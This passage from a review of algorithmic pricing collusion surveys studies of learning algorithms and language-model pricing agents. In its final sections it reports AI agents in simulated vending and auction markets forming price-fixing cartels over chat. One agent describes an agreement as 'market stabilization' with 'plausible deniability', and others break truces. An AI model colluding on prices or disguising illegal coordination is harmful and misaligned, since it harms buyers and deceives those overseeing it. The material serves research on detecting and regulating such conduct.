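The market is also unusually stable, with constant demand and costs and no sellers entering or leaving. Calvano and colleagues relaxed several of these assumptions one at a time. Random swings in demand lowered the index to 0.80, or to 0.70 when the swings were larger. Random entry and exit had the largest effect, lowering the index below 0.60. Punishments became mild, and a sizeable share of price cuts were profitable. The researchers did not test lasting cost changes that affect only one seller. An agent facing such changes can't easily tell whether its rival has cut its price to undercut it or because the rival's costs have fallen, and punishing a cut caused by lower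 costs would start a needless price war.

### How much the set-up decides

Fourteen of the 15 prices available to the simulated agents are above the competitive price or within 0.01 of it. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that two sellers picking from this list at random would charge 1.70 on average and earn 0.2799 each. That profit gives an index of 0.50 before any learning. If the list ran evenly from just above cost to the same distance above the competitive price, sellers pricing at random would earn over a fifth less than competitive sellers.

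The range of prices on the list affects the agents' early profits more than their final ones. When Calvano and colleagues extended the list down to just below cost, the agents still ended with a profit index above 0.60. But the list does influence how high the final profits are, and a seller who sets a high minimum price in its repricer is making a choice similar to choosing the list.

Den Boer and colleagues also dispute that the forced price cut test proves collusion. They construct a pair of strategies for the two-price market in which seller 2's agent charges the low price for one period after seller 1 undercuts it, and seller 1's agent stays low for that period too. Both then return to the high price, and the cut costs seller 1 money. On a chart this looks exactly like punishment and forgiveness, but seller 1's agent never reacts when seller 2 undercuts it, so seller 2 could take its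 customers in every period without retaliation. The pair is therefore not in equilibrium, and a test that forces only seller 1 to cut its price would not detect this.

The example shows that the price pattern alone is not enough, but Calvano and colleagues also calculated what each agent could have earned. For this pair, that calculation would have shown that seller 2 could raise its long-run profit by 9 percent. If neither agent can gain by changing its prices and both charge far more than the competitive price, undercutting must be unprofitable, and in this market only the rival's reaction can make it so. This argument holds strictly for the half of the sessions in which neither agent could have done any better.

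In the two-price market, den Boer and colleagues could classify every outcome. About 43 percent of the 1,000 simulations ended in a collusive equilibrium and 4 percent in a competitive one. The other 53 percent ended in strategies that do not form an equilibrium, though prices were often still high. Across all simulations, both sellers charged the high price about 75 percent of the time. Their standard for equilibrium is stricter than the one Calvano and colleagues used for their main result, because each agent has to respond optimally even in situations that never arise. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that Q-learning agents collude systematically, and it means the profit gain index overstates how much of the extra profit comes from collusion.

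### Faster learning

Calvano and colleagues suggested that more advanced algorithms might learn to collude sooner. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested this in the same market with soft actor-critic, a method that replaces Q-learning's table with neural networks. One network estimates the long-run value of any price in any situation, and another chooses the prices. A Q-learning table stores separate estimates for 1.74 and 1.78, but when a network updates its estimate for one price, its estimates for nearby prices change too. The agent experiments less in situations where it has learned what works. It also maximises average profit per period, so it needs no discount factor.

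Frick ran 100 simulations of 50,000 periods each. Prices first fell towards the competitive level and then rose. At the end, the profit gain index averaged about 0.30 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.60. Frick then stopped the learning and forced each agent in turn to cut its price for one period. The cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of these tests. In those cases, the rival typically retaliated for one period, and then the two agents raised their prices step by step, matching each other. Frick's abstract gives the 36 percent as a share of simulations, but it is a share of tests on individual agents, two per simulation.

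The 36 percent cannot be read directly as a rate of collusion, because a price cut can be unprofitable even without collusion. Near the competitive price, a cut gains little whether or not the rival retaliates. After only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to that level, 41 percent of the cuts were already unprofitable. An unprofitable cut is therefore evidence of collusion only when prices are well above the competitive level. The correlation between passing the test and earning more was also weak, at 0.20.

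Frick also reports that when a price cut was profitable, it typically raised profit by only hundredths of a percent. The prices explain such small gains just as well as the possibility that the agents had almost learned to deter undercutting. At an index of 0.30, both sellers charge about 1.56, and the best possible cut raises one period's profit by 0.9 percent. Averaged over the 100 periods Frick measured, the gain is about 0.01 percent even if the rival never reacts, or about 0.05 percent with a discount factor of 0.95.

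The study weakens the objection that collusion takes hundreds of thousands of periods. It also answers a related criticism drawn from earlier work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, which Frick cites. Agents in that work learned much faster because they used economic knowledge to work out what other prices would have earned, but they typically ended up at competitive prices. Frick's agents had no such knowledge, and some still learned to punish undercutting. With three sellers, learning took about as long, and 30 percent of sessions passed the test. With four, it took about 100,000 periods for a sizeable share of price cuts to become unprofitable.

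These algorithms do not collude reliably. Their average index of 0.30 is lower than two sellers would get by choosing prices at random, which is 0.40 according to Frick and 0.50 according to den Boer and colleagues' figures. Frick acknowledges that firms are less likely to deploy software that often fails to settle, but assumes that both sellers have already committed to learning algorithms, an assumption den Boer and colleagues dispute. Neither side has tested fast learners from different vendors in a market where costs change and sellers enter and leave, so how often they would collude there is unknown.

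Frick briefly tried an even faster method, proximal policy optimisation, which learns only from the prices its current strategy produces. It reached an index above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, or seven months if a period lasts an hour. But these agents had not learned to punish their rival, and charged high prices whatever it did.

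## How prices rise without any threat of punishment

Prices can stay high without retaliation, as they did with Frick's fastest learners. This can also happen when pricing agents misjudge how buyers respond to price, or when one agent reacts so quickly that a slower rival gains nothing by cutting its price. High prices can even result when one agent learns correctly and its rival doesn't respond to it at all.

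### Price tests that mislead both sellers

Software that learns about demand has to test prices. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) reports that price tests in online retail usually treat the seller as a monopolist. The software charges a price, records the profit and ignores competitors' prices. This keeps the problem simple, but it can mislead two sellers who test prices at the same time.

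In the simulated market, two sellers have no costs, and each sells a quantity equal to 0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × its rival's price. The competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. The table shows what seller 1 would record if it tested three prices.

| Price seller 1 tests | Sales if seller 2 stays at 0.40 | Profit | Sales if seller 2 tests the same price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
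| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.144 | 0.36 | 0.144 |
| 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.108 | 0.30 | 0.180 |
| 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.24 | 0.192 |

When seller 1 raises its price from 0.40 to 0.60, it loses half its sales if seller 2 stays at 0.40, but only a sixth if seller 2 happens to make the same increase at the same time. Its best price is 0.40 in the first case and appears to be 0.80 in the second. Seller 1 records only its own prices and sales, so it can't tell which case it is in. Once both charge 0.80, seller 1 could raise its profit by a third, to 0.256, by cutting its price to 0.53 while seller 2 stayed at 0.80. It never finds this out, because whenever it tests a lower price, seller 2 does too.

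The size of the error depends on how closely the two prices move together. Let $r$ be the average change in the rival's price when a seller's own price rises by one unit. A seller that leaves out the rival's price estimates that its sales fall by $0.9-0.6r$ per unit of price, when they really fall by 0.9. If both sellers make the same error and charge the price that looks best, they settle at

$$p=\frac{0.48}{1.2-0.6r}$$

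This gives 0.40 when the prices are uncorrelated ($r=0$), 0.53 at $r=0.5$ and 0.80 when they are perfectly correlated ($r=1$). If the prices tend to move in opposite directions, the result is below the competitive price. The error makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Hansen and colleagues call it an overestimate of price sensitivity, but the calculations in their online appendix show an underestimate.

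Independent sellers can end up testing the same prices together because some learning methods leave nothing to chance. The sellers in this study use one called upper confidence bound. In every period $t$, the software charges the price with the highest value of

$$\bar\pi(p)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n(p)}}$$

where $\bar\pi(p)$ is the average profit at that price so far and $n(p)$ is the number of times the software has charged it. The second term is a bonus for prices it has rarely tried.

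Suppose the sellers choose only between 0.40 and 0.80, and demand has no random noise. Each has to try both prices once. If seller 1 starts with 0.80 and seller 2 with 0.40, and they swap in the next period, each has earned nothing at 0.80 and 0.24 at 0.40. Their records are now identical, so they make the same choice in every later period. Each then earns 0.192 whenever they both choose 0.80 and 0.144 whenever they both choose 0.40, and the average profit at 0.80 eventually overtakes the average at 0.40. Hansen and colleagues prove that in such a market the share of periods at the low price shrinks to zero.

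In their simulations, the sellers chose from 91 prices, and random noise affected each period's profit. With noise of up to 10 in either direction, the median price after two million periods was 0.47, and the two sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in only 3 percent of runs. With noise of up to 0.1, which is still more than half of a seller's monopoly profit, the median price was 0.75 and the prices were that close in 69 percent of runs. Large random shocks make the sellers' records differ, so their tests stop coinciding. Prices also stayed low, at 0.41 or 0.42 whatever the noise, when the software deliberately chose a random price 1 percent of the time and otherwise the most profitable one so far.

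To look for this pattern in practice, the researchers re-analysed prices for 830 products from Chen, Mislove and Wilson's 2016 study of Amazon best-sellers. Where demand appeared steadiest, judging by how evenly new reviews arrived, the top two sellers' prices moved together more closely and were higher relative to other sellers' prices. The correlation was strongest among pairs in which neither seller appeared to react automatically to competitors, which makes price matching a less likely explanation. But they could not observe which sellers used learning software, and shared changes in cost would also move prices together.

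### Agents that never correct an estimate

Agents can also get stuck at high prices if they update only their estimate for the price they have just charged. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by Banchio and Mantegazza in which this partial updating can link the agents' experiments and lead to prices above the competitive level.

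In the grinder market, two agents can get stuck at a high price even if they have no memory of past prices and so can't retaliate. Suppose each agent gives a new result a weight of 15 percent when it updates its profit estimate for a price. Both charge 1.925 and expect to earn 0.3375. They expect only 0.2229 from charging 1.473, an estimate left over from when both charged that price. An agent that undercut its rival by charging 1.473 would actually earn 0.3679, but one test raises its estimate only to 0.245. It needs ten tests, with its rival at 1.925 each time, before it prefers the lower price. If it instead calculated after each period what 1.473 would have earned against the rival's actual price, it would prefer 1.473 after ten periods without testing it.

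The agents of Asker, Fershtman and Pakes made this kind of calculation and typically reached competitive prices. But updating one price at a time does not always lead to high prices. The memoryless agents of Calvano and colleagues updated this way and finished close to the competitive price after long random experimentation.

### Would sellers correct the mistake?

In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) examine how strongly lost profit motivates sellers to correct such mistakes. They compare "oblivious" sellers, which leave competitors' prices out of their demand estimates, with "informed" sellers, which include them. All sellers face noisy demand, re-estimate it every period and add random variations to their prices.

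When two oblivious sellers phased out these variations at the same rate, most simulated markets settled above the competitive price, but prices clustered around the competitive level when one seller kept varying its price more than the other. Most of that seller's price changes don't coincide with changes by its rival, so its $r$ is close to zero and it estimates demand better. The other seller keeps losing profit. Each therefore has a reason to vary its price more than its rival does, and when all oblivious sellers keep varying their prices indefinitely, prices converge to the competitive level.

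Informed sellers also reach competitive prices without constant testing, and they earn more than oblivious ones. Wu and Zeevi conclude that every seller is better off including competitors' prices. They describe high prices among oblivious sellers as "failures to learn" rather than emergent collusion.

That conclusion assumes that oblivious sellers notice the problem and respond by testing more. Wu and Zeevi consider matching test schedules unlikely without explicit coordination, but a shared repricer's default settings could produce them. If both sellers let their tests fade and happen to settle near the monopoly price, each also earns more than it would in a market of informed sellers. Hansen and colleagues similarly suggest that firms may have a joint incentive to be "willfully misspecified". In their market, two sellers charging 0.80 would each lose a quarter of their profit if both corrected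 the mistake.

### When one seller reprices faster

Even sellers who know demand perfectly can charge more than the competitive price if one of them reacts faster. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied hourly prices for over-the-counter drugs at five large US online retailers. Some updated prices within the hour, others daily or weekly, and the fastest reacted quickly to slower rivals' changes. The retailer with daily updates charged 10 percent more than the fastest retailer for the same products, and those with weekly updates charged about 30 percent more.

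In a letter to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, MacKay and Brown explain that slow rivals may "give up" on price competition when a fast seller can always respond. The slow sellers then charge high prices, and the fast seller charges less than they do but more than it would if they all set prices at the same time.

Suppose that in the grinder market, the slow seller sets its price once a day and the fast seller's repricer responds within five minutes. The table shows the result for two repricer rules.

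| How the fast seller responds | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speed advantage, both set prices together | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Charges its most profitable price | 1.64 | 1.545 | 0.237 | 0.295 |
| Always matches the slow seller | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |

In the middle row, the slow seller could cut its price to 1.50 and earn 0.254 until the fast seller responded. After that it would earn 0.228 for the rest of the day, less than the 0.237 it gets by staying at 1.64, so it has no reason to cut. Both sellers earn more than they would at the competitive price, the fast one 32 percent more. The fast seller always charges the price that earns it the most at that moment, so it never gives up profit to punish its rival.

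The matching rule in the last row is harder to tell apart from a threat. With its rival at 1.925, the fast seller could earn 0.412 by charging 1.662, but its software matches the rival's price instead. The slow seller has to believe this rule will stay in place, because if it expected to be undercut, it would go back to 1.64. The fast seller therefore gets the monopoly outcome by letting a fixed rule set its price, even when undercutting would be profitable.

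The retail data fit this account but do not prove it, because they cover only five retailers and the price gaps could also reflect differences in delivery, costs or customer loyalty. If the theory is right, shoppers can't judge competition by comparing prices. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) gives the example of a shopper who finds the same pack of allergy tablets for 17, 14 and 13 dollars. All three prices could be above the competitive level, even though the 13-dollar offer looks competitive.

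### Choosing a rule in advance

In the laboratory study by Hillenbrand and colleagues, participants acted as both sellers, and each designed a pricing rule before a 50-period game and could not change it during play. The rule specified a starting price, what to do after winning the Buy Box and what to do after losing it. The sellers' software took turns setting a price from 2 to 10. The cheaper seller sold one unit, and sellers had no costs.

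The researchers compared all 67,068 distinct rules that the dashboard allowed and found that any constant price from 2 to 10 could be an equilibrium. One simple rule starts at 10, keeps its price after winning a sale and matches its rival's price after losing one. Two sellers who use it each earn an average of 5 per period. A seller who undercuts to 9 earns 9 in that period but an average of only 4.5 in each later one, which cancels the gain after eight more periods. Matching is milder than a price war but deters undercutting in the same way.

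The ready-made matching strategy and the warnings about price wars raised prices mainly by leading participants to start with higher prices and choose more lenient rules. On average, prices stayed roughly constant during a game, so the high prices came from participants' initial choices and not from what the software did later. Adding a menu of ready-made strategies did not raise prices further, but it led participants towards rules that were harder to exploit. A seller who uses the vendor's defaults may therefore get a high price without any learning software.

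### A sound learner and an unresponsive rival

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that high prices can also arise when one seller's software learns well and the other's ignores its competitor. In their basic market, a buyer purchases one unit from the cheaper seller if the price is at most 1, and the sellers have no costs, so the competitive price is close to 0 and the monopoly price is 1.

Suppose one of two sellers uses a no-regret algorithm, which over many rounds earns on average about as much as the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. The rival picks a price between 0 and 1 uniformly at random every round, and the lower price wins the sale. If the algorithm charges $p$, it wins with probability $1-p$ and earns $p(1-p)$ on average. This is highest at 0.50, where the algorithm earns 0.25. The rival wins whenever its price is below 0.50, and earns 0.125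 on average. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, although competition would bring the price close to 0.

The unresponsive seller can earn more by choosing different probabilities. It can set them so that, for every price $p$ between 0.37 and 1, it charges more than $p$ with probability $0.37/p$. The learner then earns 0.37 on average at every price in that range, so a tiny adjustment to the probabilities can lead it to a price just below 1. The unresponsive seller charges 1 in 37 percent of rounds and loses those sales to the learner. It undercuts the learner in the other rounds, and its average over all rounds is also 0.37. Buyers pay about 0.74 on average, which matches the researchers' computations.

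Their theorem is more general. If one seller uses any no-regret algorithm, and the other uses any pricing method that earns at least as much as pricing at random would, then in the long run both earn at least a fixed share of monopoly profit, however small the price steps. If the first seller's algorithm is slightly stronger, so that it could not have gained by replacing every use of one price with another, the second seller can choose a fixed mix of prices that also produces an equilibrium, in which neither seller can gain appreciably by switching to any other algorithm.

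The proof guarantees the second seller only about 1 percent of monopoly profit and the learner far less, both much smaller than the computed shares. The theorem covers two sellers who can see each other's price probabilities, in a market where buyers always purchase from one of them. It doesn't cover the grinder market, where buyers can walk away, so high prices reduce sales. A version of the theorem in which the higher-priced seller keeps some customers also requires buyers to be sensitive enough to price differences. If both sellers use the stronger type of learner, or one of several common no-regret methods, prices fall to the competitive level.

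The unresponsive seller is in a similar position to the slow seller in the grinder market. When the learner charges just under 1, the seller could earn almost 1 per round for a while by always undercutting it, but the learner would eventually follow the price down. A seller who understands this may keep its prices high on purpose, though pricing at random can have a similar result.

### Is any of this collusion?

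Economists usually count high prices as collusion only if rewards and punishments sustain them. Otherwise, they reason, the high prices come from a seller's failure to maximise its profit. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) draw this distinction in the title of their paper, *Algorithmic Collusion, Genuine and Spurious*. The reasoning fits the sellers with mistaken demand estimates well. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that it fails for their equilibrium, where neither seller threatens the other and neither could earn more by switching to another algorithm. They suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases.

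Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, argues that this is not collusion, because collusion requires at least two complicit parties, each of which had a reasonable strategy that was not collusive. The learner is already finding the best response to the demand it faces, as any good pricing algorithm should, so there is nothing it should do differently. Only the unresponsive seller is behaving non-competitively. Hartline also rejects the claim that this seller's behaviour is reasonable because it maximises long-run profit. Competitive prices require each seller to do the best it can in a single period, and he thinks maximising over the whole repeated game is the behaviour regulators need to curb.

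Hartline's argument about complicity is convincing, and it also applies to the fast seller that charges its most profitable price. MacKay and Brown also say of their fast and slow sellers that "they are not colluding". It is less clear whether the argument covers a seller that uses the matching rule, because that seller has committed to passing up profitable price cuts. Sellers who discover that their software misjudges demand, and keep it because prices are high, can no longer say that the outcome is only a mistake.

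The right remedy depends more on what causes the high prices than on what they are called. A ban on retaliation would not correct the misjudged price tests, but random testing or including competitors' prices in the estimates could. In the leader-follower example, the fast seller only charges its most profitable price, so there is no mistake to correct and no retaliation to ban. Making both sellers set prices at the same moment would bring the price back to 1.473, because the high price depends entirely on the difference in speed.

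Hartline told Quanta Magazine that his preferred solution to the unresponsive seller is to ban all pricing algorithms except the stronger type of no-regret learner. The ban would also apply to a shop that simply sets its prices badly. "Historically, that hasn't been illegal," Aaron Roth says in the same article. Hartline accepts that a regulator may struggle to tell a naive seller from one manipulating the market. He concludes that regulation has to cover both, and that this may be difficult in practice.

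## Language-model agents told to maximise profit

Hartline would permit or ban pricing agents according to how they learn. An agent built on a language model is hard to classify this way, because nobody programs a pricing method into it. Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to give answers people find helpful. A seller can describe a shop in ordinary language and ask the model what to charge.

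In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language-model agents told to maximise profit into Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market, the grinder market from the earlier sections. Later versions of the paper add experiments up to February 2026.

### How a language model sets a price

In every period, each agent receives one long message. It opens with the goal, to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run". It then gives the cost of a unit, a price above which no customer would buy, and two notes the agent wrote in the previous period, one with its plans and one with its insights. A log of up to 100 past periods follows, listing the agent's own prices, sales and profits and its rival's prices. The agent replies with its observations, new versions of both notes and a price. The model retains nothing between periods,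 so the notes and the log are its only memory of earlier periods.

In one example, the log after the first period lists the agent's price of 1.50, its rival's price of 2.76, the agent's sales of 87.58 per 100 potential buyers and its profit of 43.79. The agent planned to start a little above cost, see how much it sold and then raise the price in steps. A Q-learning agent would then have corrected one of the 3,375 cells in its table.

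The message leaves out the demand formula and the fact that the rival is also software. It doesn't mention retaliation or suggest avoiding price wars, and the agents can't contact each other.

A language model can skip the long training because it already has general knowledge about selling. When Fish and colleagues asked new agents with no market history whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, all 40 answers were yes. They also tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 as the only seller in a market. It found good prices within 100 periods and earned 99 percent of the best possible profit in 96 percent of the remaining periods. In a further test, all 12 runs reached the monopoly price when the model kept its notes from one period to the next, but only 6 of 12 did when the researchers erased the notes after each period.

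Other models available at the time did much worse. GPT-3.5 settled on a steady price in only one of three runs. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of three runs, writing in one refusal that its recommendations could manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers.

The two-seller experiments lasted 300 periods, which is 25 hours if each period takes five minutes, or 12.5 days if each takes an hour. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents needed 850,000 periods on average.

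### Two harmless-looking prompts

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024. Both sellers used GPT-4 agents, which received the same prompt in each run. The researchers tested two prompts, running the market 21 times with each. Both prompts included the profit goal and a request to explore many pricing strategies. In the first, the researchers added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged risky or aggressive tests and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

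Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. With the first prompt, they were sometimes above even the monopoly price of 1.925, and total profits were close to the monopoly level. With the second, prices were substantially lower, averaging 1.689 over the last 50 periods, and each seller earned 28.6 per 100 potential buyers, which is a profit gain index of 0.55.

A seller could easily write the first prompt without thinking about rivals, since it only repeats that profit matters. The prompts differ in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate which phrase caused the difference. But the information that lower prices sell more can't explain it, because the agents with the first prompt had that information too.

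The effect of a prompt's wording is hard to predict. Impatience should make collusion harder, so the researchers created a third prompt by adding to the second that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". In 12 runs the average price was 1.685, practically unchanged, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars.

Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random, when one product was better than the other, and when the two sellers used different prompts. In that last case, the agent with the second prompt charged less than its rival and earned more.

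The most recent test used GPT-5.2, released two years after the main experiment, with the first prompt and again 21 runs. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2 per 100 potential buyers, which gives an index of 0.43. Two sellers who both charged 1.79 throughout would each earn 32.5, so prices must have varied a good deal between runs, between the two sellers or over time. The more capable model still priced above the competitive level on average, but it did not produce consistent collusion.

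### What the agents wrote about price wars

The agents' notes provide evidence that a table of Q-values can't. Fish and colleagues split all the plans from the main experiment into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60 percent of the 221 came from agents with the first prompt.

The text a model writes before choosing a price may not be the reason for its choice. To test this, the researchers rewound each run to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a single sentence and let it choose again. On average, sentences that warned of price wars raised the price by 0.039 over 3,024 trials, while sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038 over 4,032 trials.

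In both tests, Fish and colleagues also erased the agent's insights, and this alone could have changed prices. But it can't explain why prices rose in one test and fell in the other, so the content of the sentences must have had an effect. The effect was modest, since a warning about price wars moved the price by roughly a twelfth of the distance between the competitive and monopoly levels. Few of the agents' own sentences contained such a warning. The researchers therefore describe concern about price wars as only part of the explanation.

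The agents also followed each other's prices to some extent. With the first prompt, a rival's price cut of 10 cents predicted a cut of about 1 cent in the next period. With the second prompt, it predicted a cut of about a fifth of a cent. The next section covers tests of whether such mild responses would make undercutting unprofitable.

A seller would not learn this by asking the model. In October 2024, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether its pricing help would lead them to collude or form a cartel. It replied that it wouldn't help with that, and called coordinated pricing illegal and unethical in many jurisdictions. The reply may well be accurate about requests to form a cartel, but it doesn't predict what the agent will do when given a profit goal and a log of prices.

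### More sellers and unequal agents

Competing sellers are unlikely to use identical models, prompts and data. The experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* vary these conditions separately, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download and run. The patient agents in the table had instructions to maximise profit over a long horizon.

| Sellers in the market | Average price above the competitive price |
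|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |
| One patient agent and a trained Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
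| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Patience made a clear difference here, although the third prompt of Fish and colleagues had no effect. That prompt still told agents to seek profit over many periods, with only a preference for earlier profit, whereas the short-sighted agents here were given a different horizon.

Three sellers may have reached their high figure without colluding more tightly than two. In the grinder market, a third seller would lower the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.37 and raise the monopoly price from 1.93 to 2.00. The monopoly price would then be 46 percent above the competitive price, compared with 31 percent for two sellers, so the same degree of collusion would produce a larger percentage. Coordination was slower with three sellers than with two, and slower still with four. Five sellers never reached lasting collusion during the experiment.

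Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did little to prevent collusion. The larger model settled on a high price and the smaller one followed, though this took longer than with two equal agents. Against a Q-learning rival, prices did not settle into sustained collusion within 1,000 periods. The study therefore classes this result as weak collusion, even where prices were 8 percent too high, which would still matter to buyers.

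### Models from different developers

The Competition and Markets Authority concludes from the fragility study that more agents, and more varied ones, can reduce the risk of collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that variety is enough. Lee used the grinder market with four sellers, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each seller ran the cheapest available version of Gemini, Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, with reasoning set to the minimum. The prompt was a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' first prompt. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each.

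When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. The GPT sellers captured none of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they drove buyers away. This hurts both buyers and sellers, and looks more like misjudged demand than collusion.

Having four sellers therefore does not guarantee low prices. The 11 percent increase that four agents reached in the fragility study would correspond to an index of about 0.29 in Lee's market, close to the result for Lee's DeepSeek sellers. The fragility study also used a DeepSeek model, so its weak result for four sellers may be due as much to the model as to the number of sellers.

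Mixing models made no significant difference to collusion on average. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected from their participants' results in single-model markets, and markets that included Claude were less collusive than expected. Only the market with one seller per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep any market from settling. Lee also cites a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of agents from different developers colluded about as much as matched pairs.

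Gemini opened at higher prices than the other models and settled at the highest prices. In mixed markets, however, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The other models priced a few cents below Gemini, and once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five.

A price difference of a few cents has a large effect on profit in this market. If two sellers charge 2.05 and the other two charge 2.00, the higher-priced pair earn 0.185 each per potential buyer and the lower-priced pair earn 0.216, about 16 percent more. All four still earn over twice the competitive profit of 0.08. Fish and colleagues saw the same pattern when agents given one of their two prompts competed against agents given the other. An investigator who looked only for the most profitable seller could therefore miss the one whose agent had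 raised the price.

Agents can also collude without agreeing on a price. Lee describes a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two language-model agents each sold two products and chose how much of each to supply. Without communicating, each agent withdrew from the product its rival could supply more cheaply. Some of this specialisation saves costs, but it leaves buyers with less competition for each product.

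### Tuning the prompt for profit

A seller, or more likely a vendor, may keep improving a prompt that already works, using software that repeatedly tests it, examines the results and rewrites it. Tian tried this in simulated two-seller markets. Both agents received the same general guidance, which was blank at first. After each round, another language model read the market records and revised the guidance to raise profits, under instructions not to turn it into a secret channel between the agents.

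The agents already charged supracompetitive prices before the first revision, and total profit did not change significantly afterwards. But prices fluctuated less, the two sellers shared profits more evenly, and after three rounds each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly level. The revised guidance advised the agents to keep a stable discount relative to the other seller, avoid identical prices and find the highest prices the market would bear. It had similar effects in markets that the optimiser had not used to revise it.

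The statistical support is weak. The improvement after the third round had a p-value of 0.03, which Tian did not correct for comparing several rounds. The optimiser also read both agents' records and wrote the guidance for both, so the set-up resembles a vendor serving two sellers more than two sellers acting independently. If two rival sellers each tuned their own prompts, they might well end up undercutting each other. But a vendor that improves one prompt for all its customers, judging it by their combined profits, could make their prices steadier without intending any coordination.

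### Agents that can write to each other

In all of these experiments the agents could communicate only through their prices. Agents that can also send messages can agree on prices outright, which is explicit collusion even if no person asked for it. Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, simulated two sellers in English and in Portuguese. Prices stabilised above the competitive level even though the agents were not told to collude, and communication strengthened the effect. The results also differed between the two languages.

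The simulated auction in *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* included an optional chat channel. The agents' only goal was to "maximize cumulative profit across the whole trading session". Models from every major developer repeatedly used the channel to form cartels and set price floors. One agent proposed that all sellers ask for 63 in the next cycle and that nobody undercut that price.

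The longest series of such tests comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that lets language models run simulated vending-machine businesses. TechFeed explains that in the company's Vending-Bench 2 benchmark, a single agent starts with $500, has a simulated year to buy stock, set prices and deal with customers, and is scored only on its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents compete at the same location and can email each other, trade and transfer money.

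Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel in the Arena and recruited all three competitors, according to Claude World. The price of bottled water rose to $3, Futurism reports, and the agent wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that the later Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than its predecessors did.

The trend reversed in June with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every case of price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, and GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations inside the company, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable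 5 also had more chances to collude because it sent other agents roughly six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, but the share of its emails about coordination was also more than double.

Fable 5's messages connected its plans with price-fixing. In one run, it wrote that fixing prices with competitors was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a pricing agreement to a competitor and wrote that this could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

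In the round of 24 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 faced OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents knew their competitors were AI systems but saw them only under human pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which draws on Andon Labs' post, Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed dividing up products or setting price floors. Over all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

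Some press reports, including one in Vending Times, give Opus 5's result in this competition as 11,182 dollars, the highest average balance. TechFeed traces that figure to the single-agent benchmark, where Opus 5 averaged 11,181.87 dollars over five runs without competitors. In the Arena, Opus 5 finished second with about 7,000 dollars, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about 7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about 3,200.

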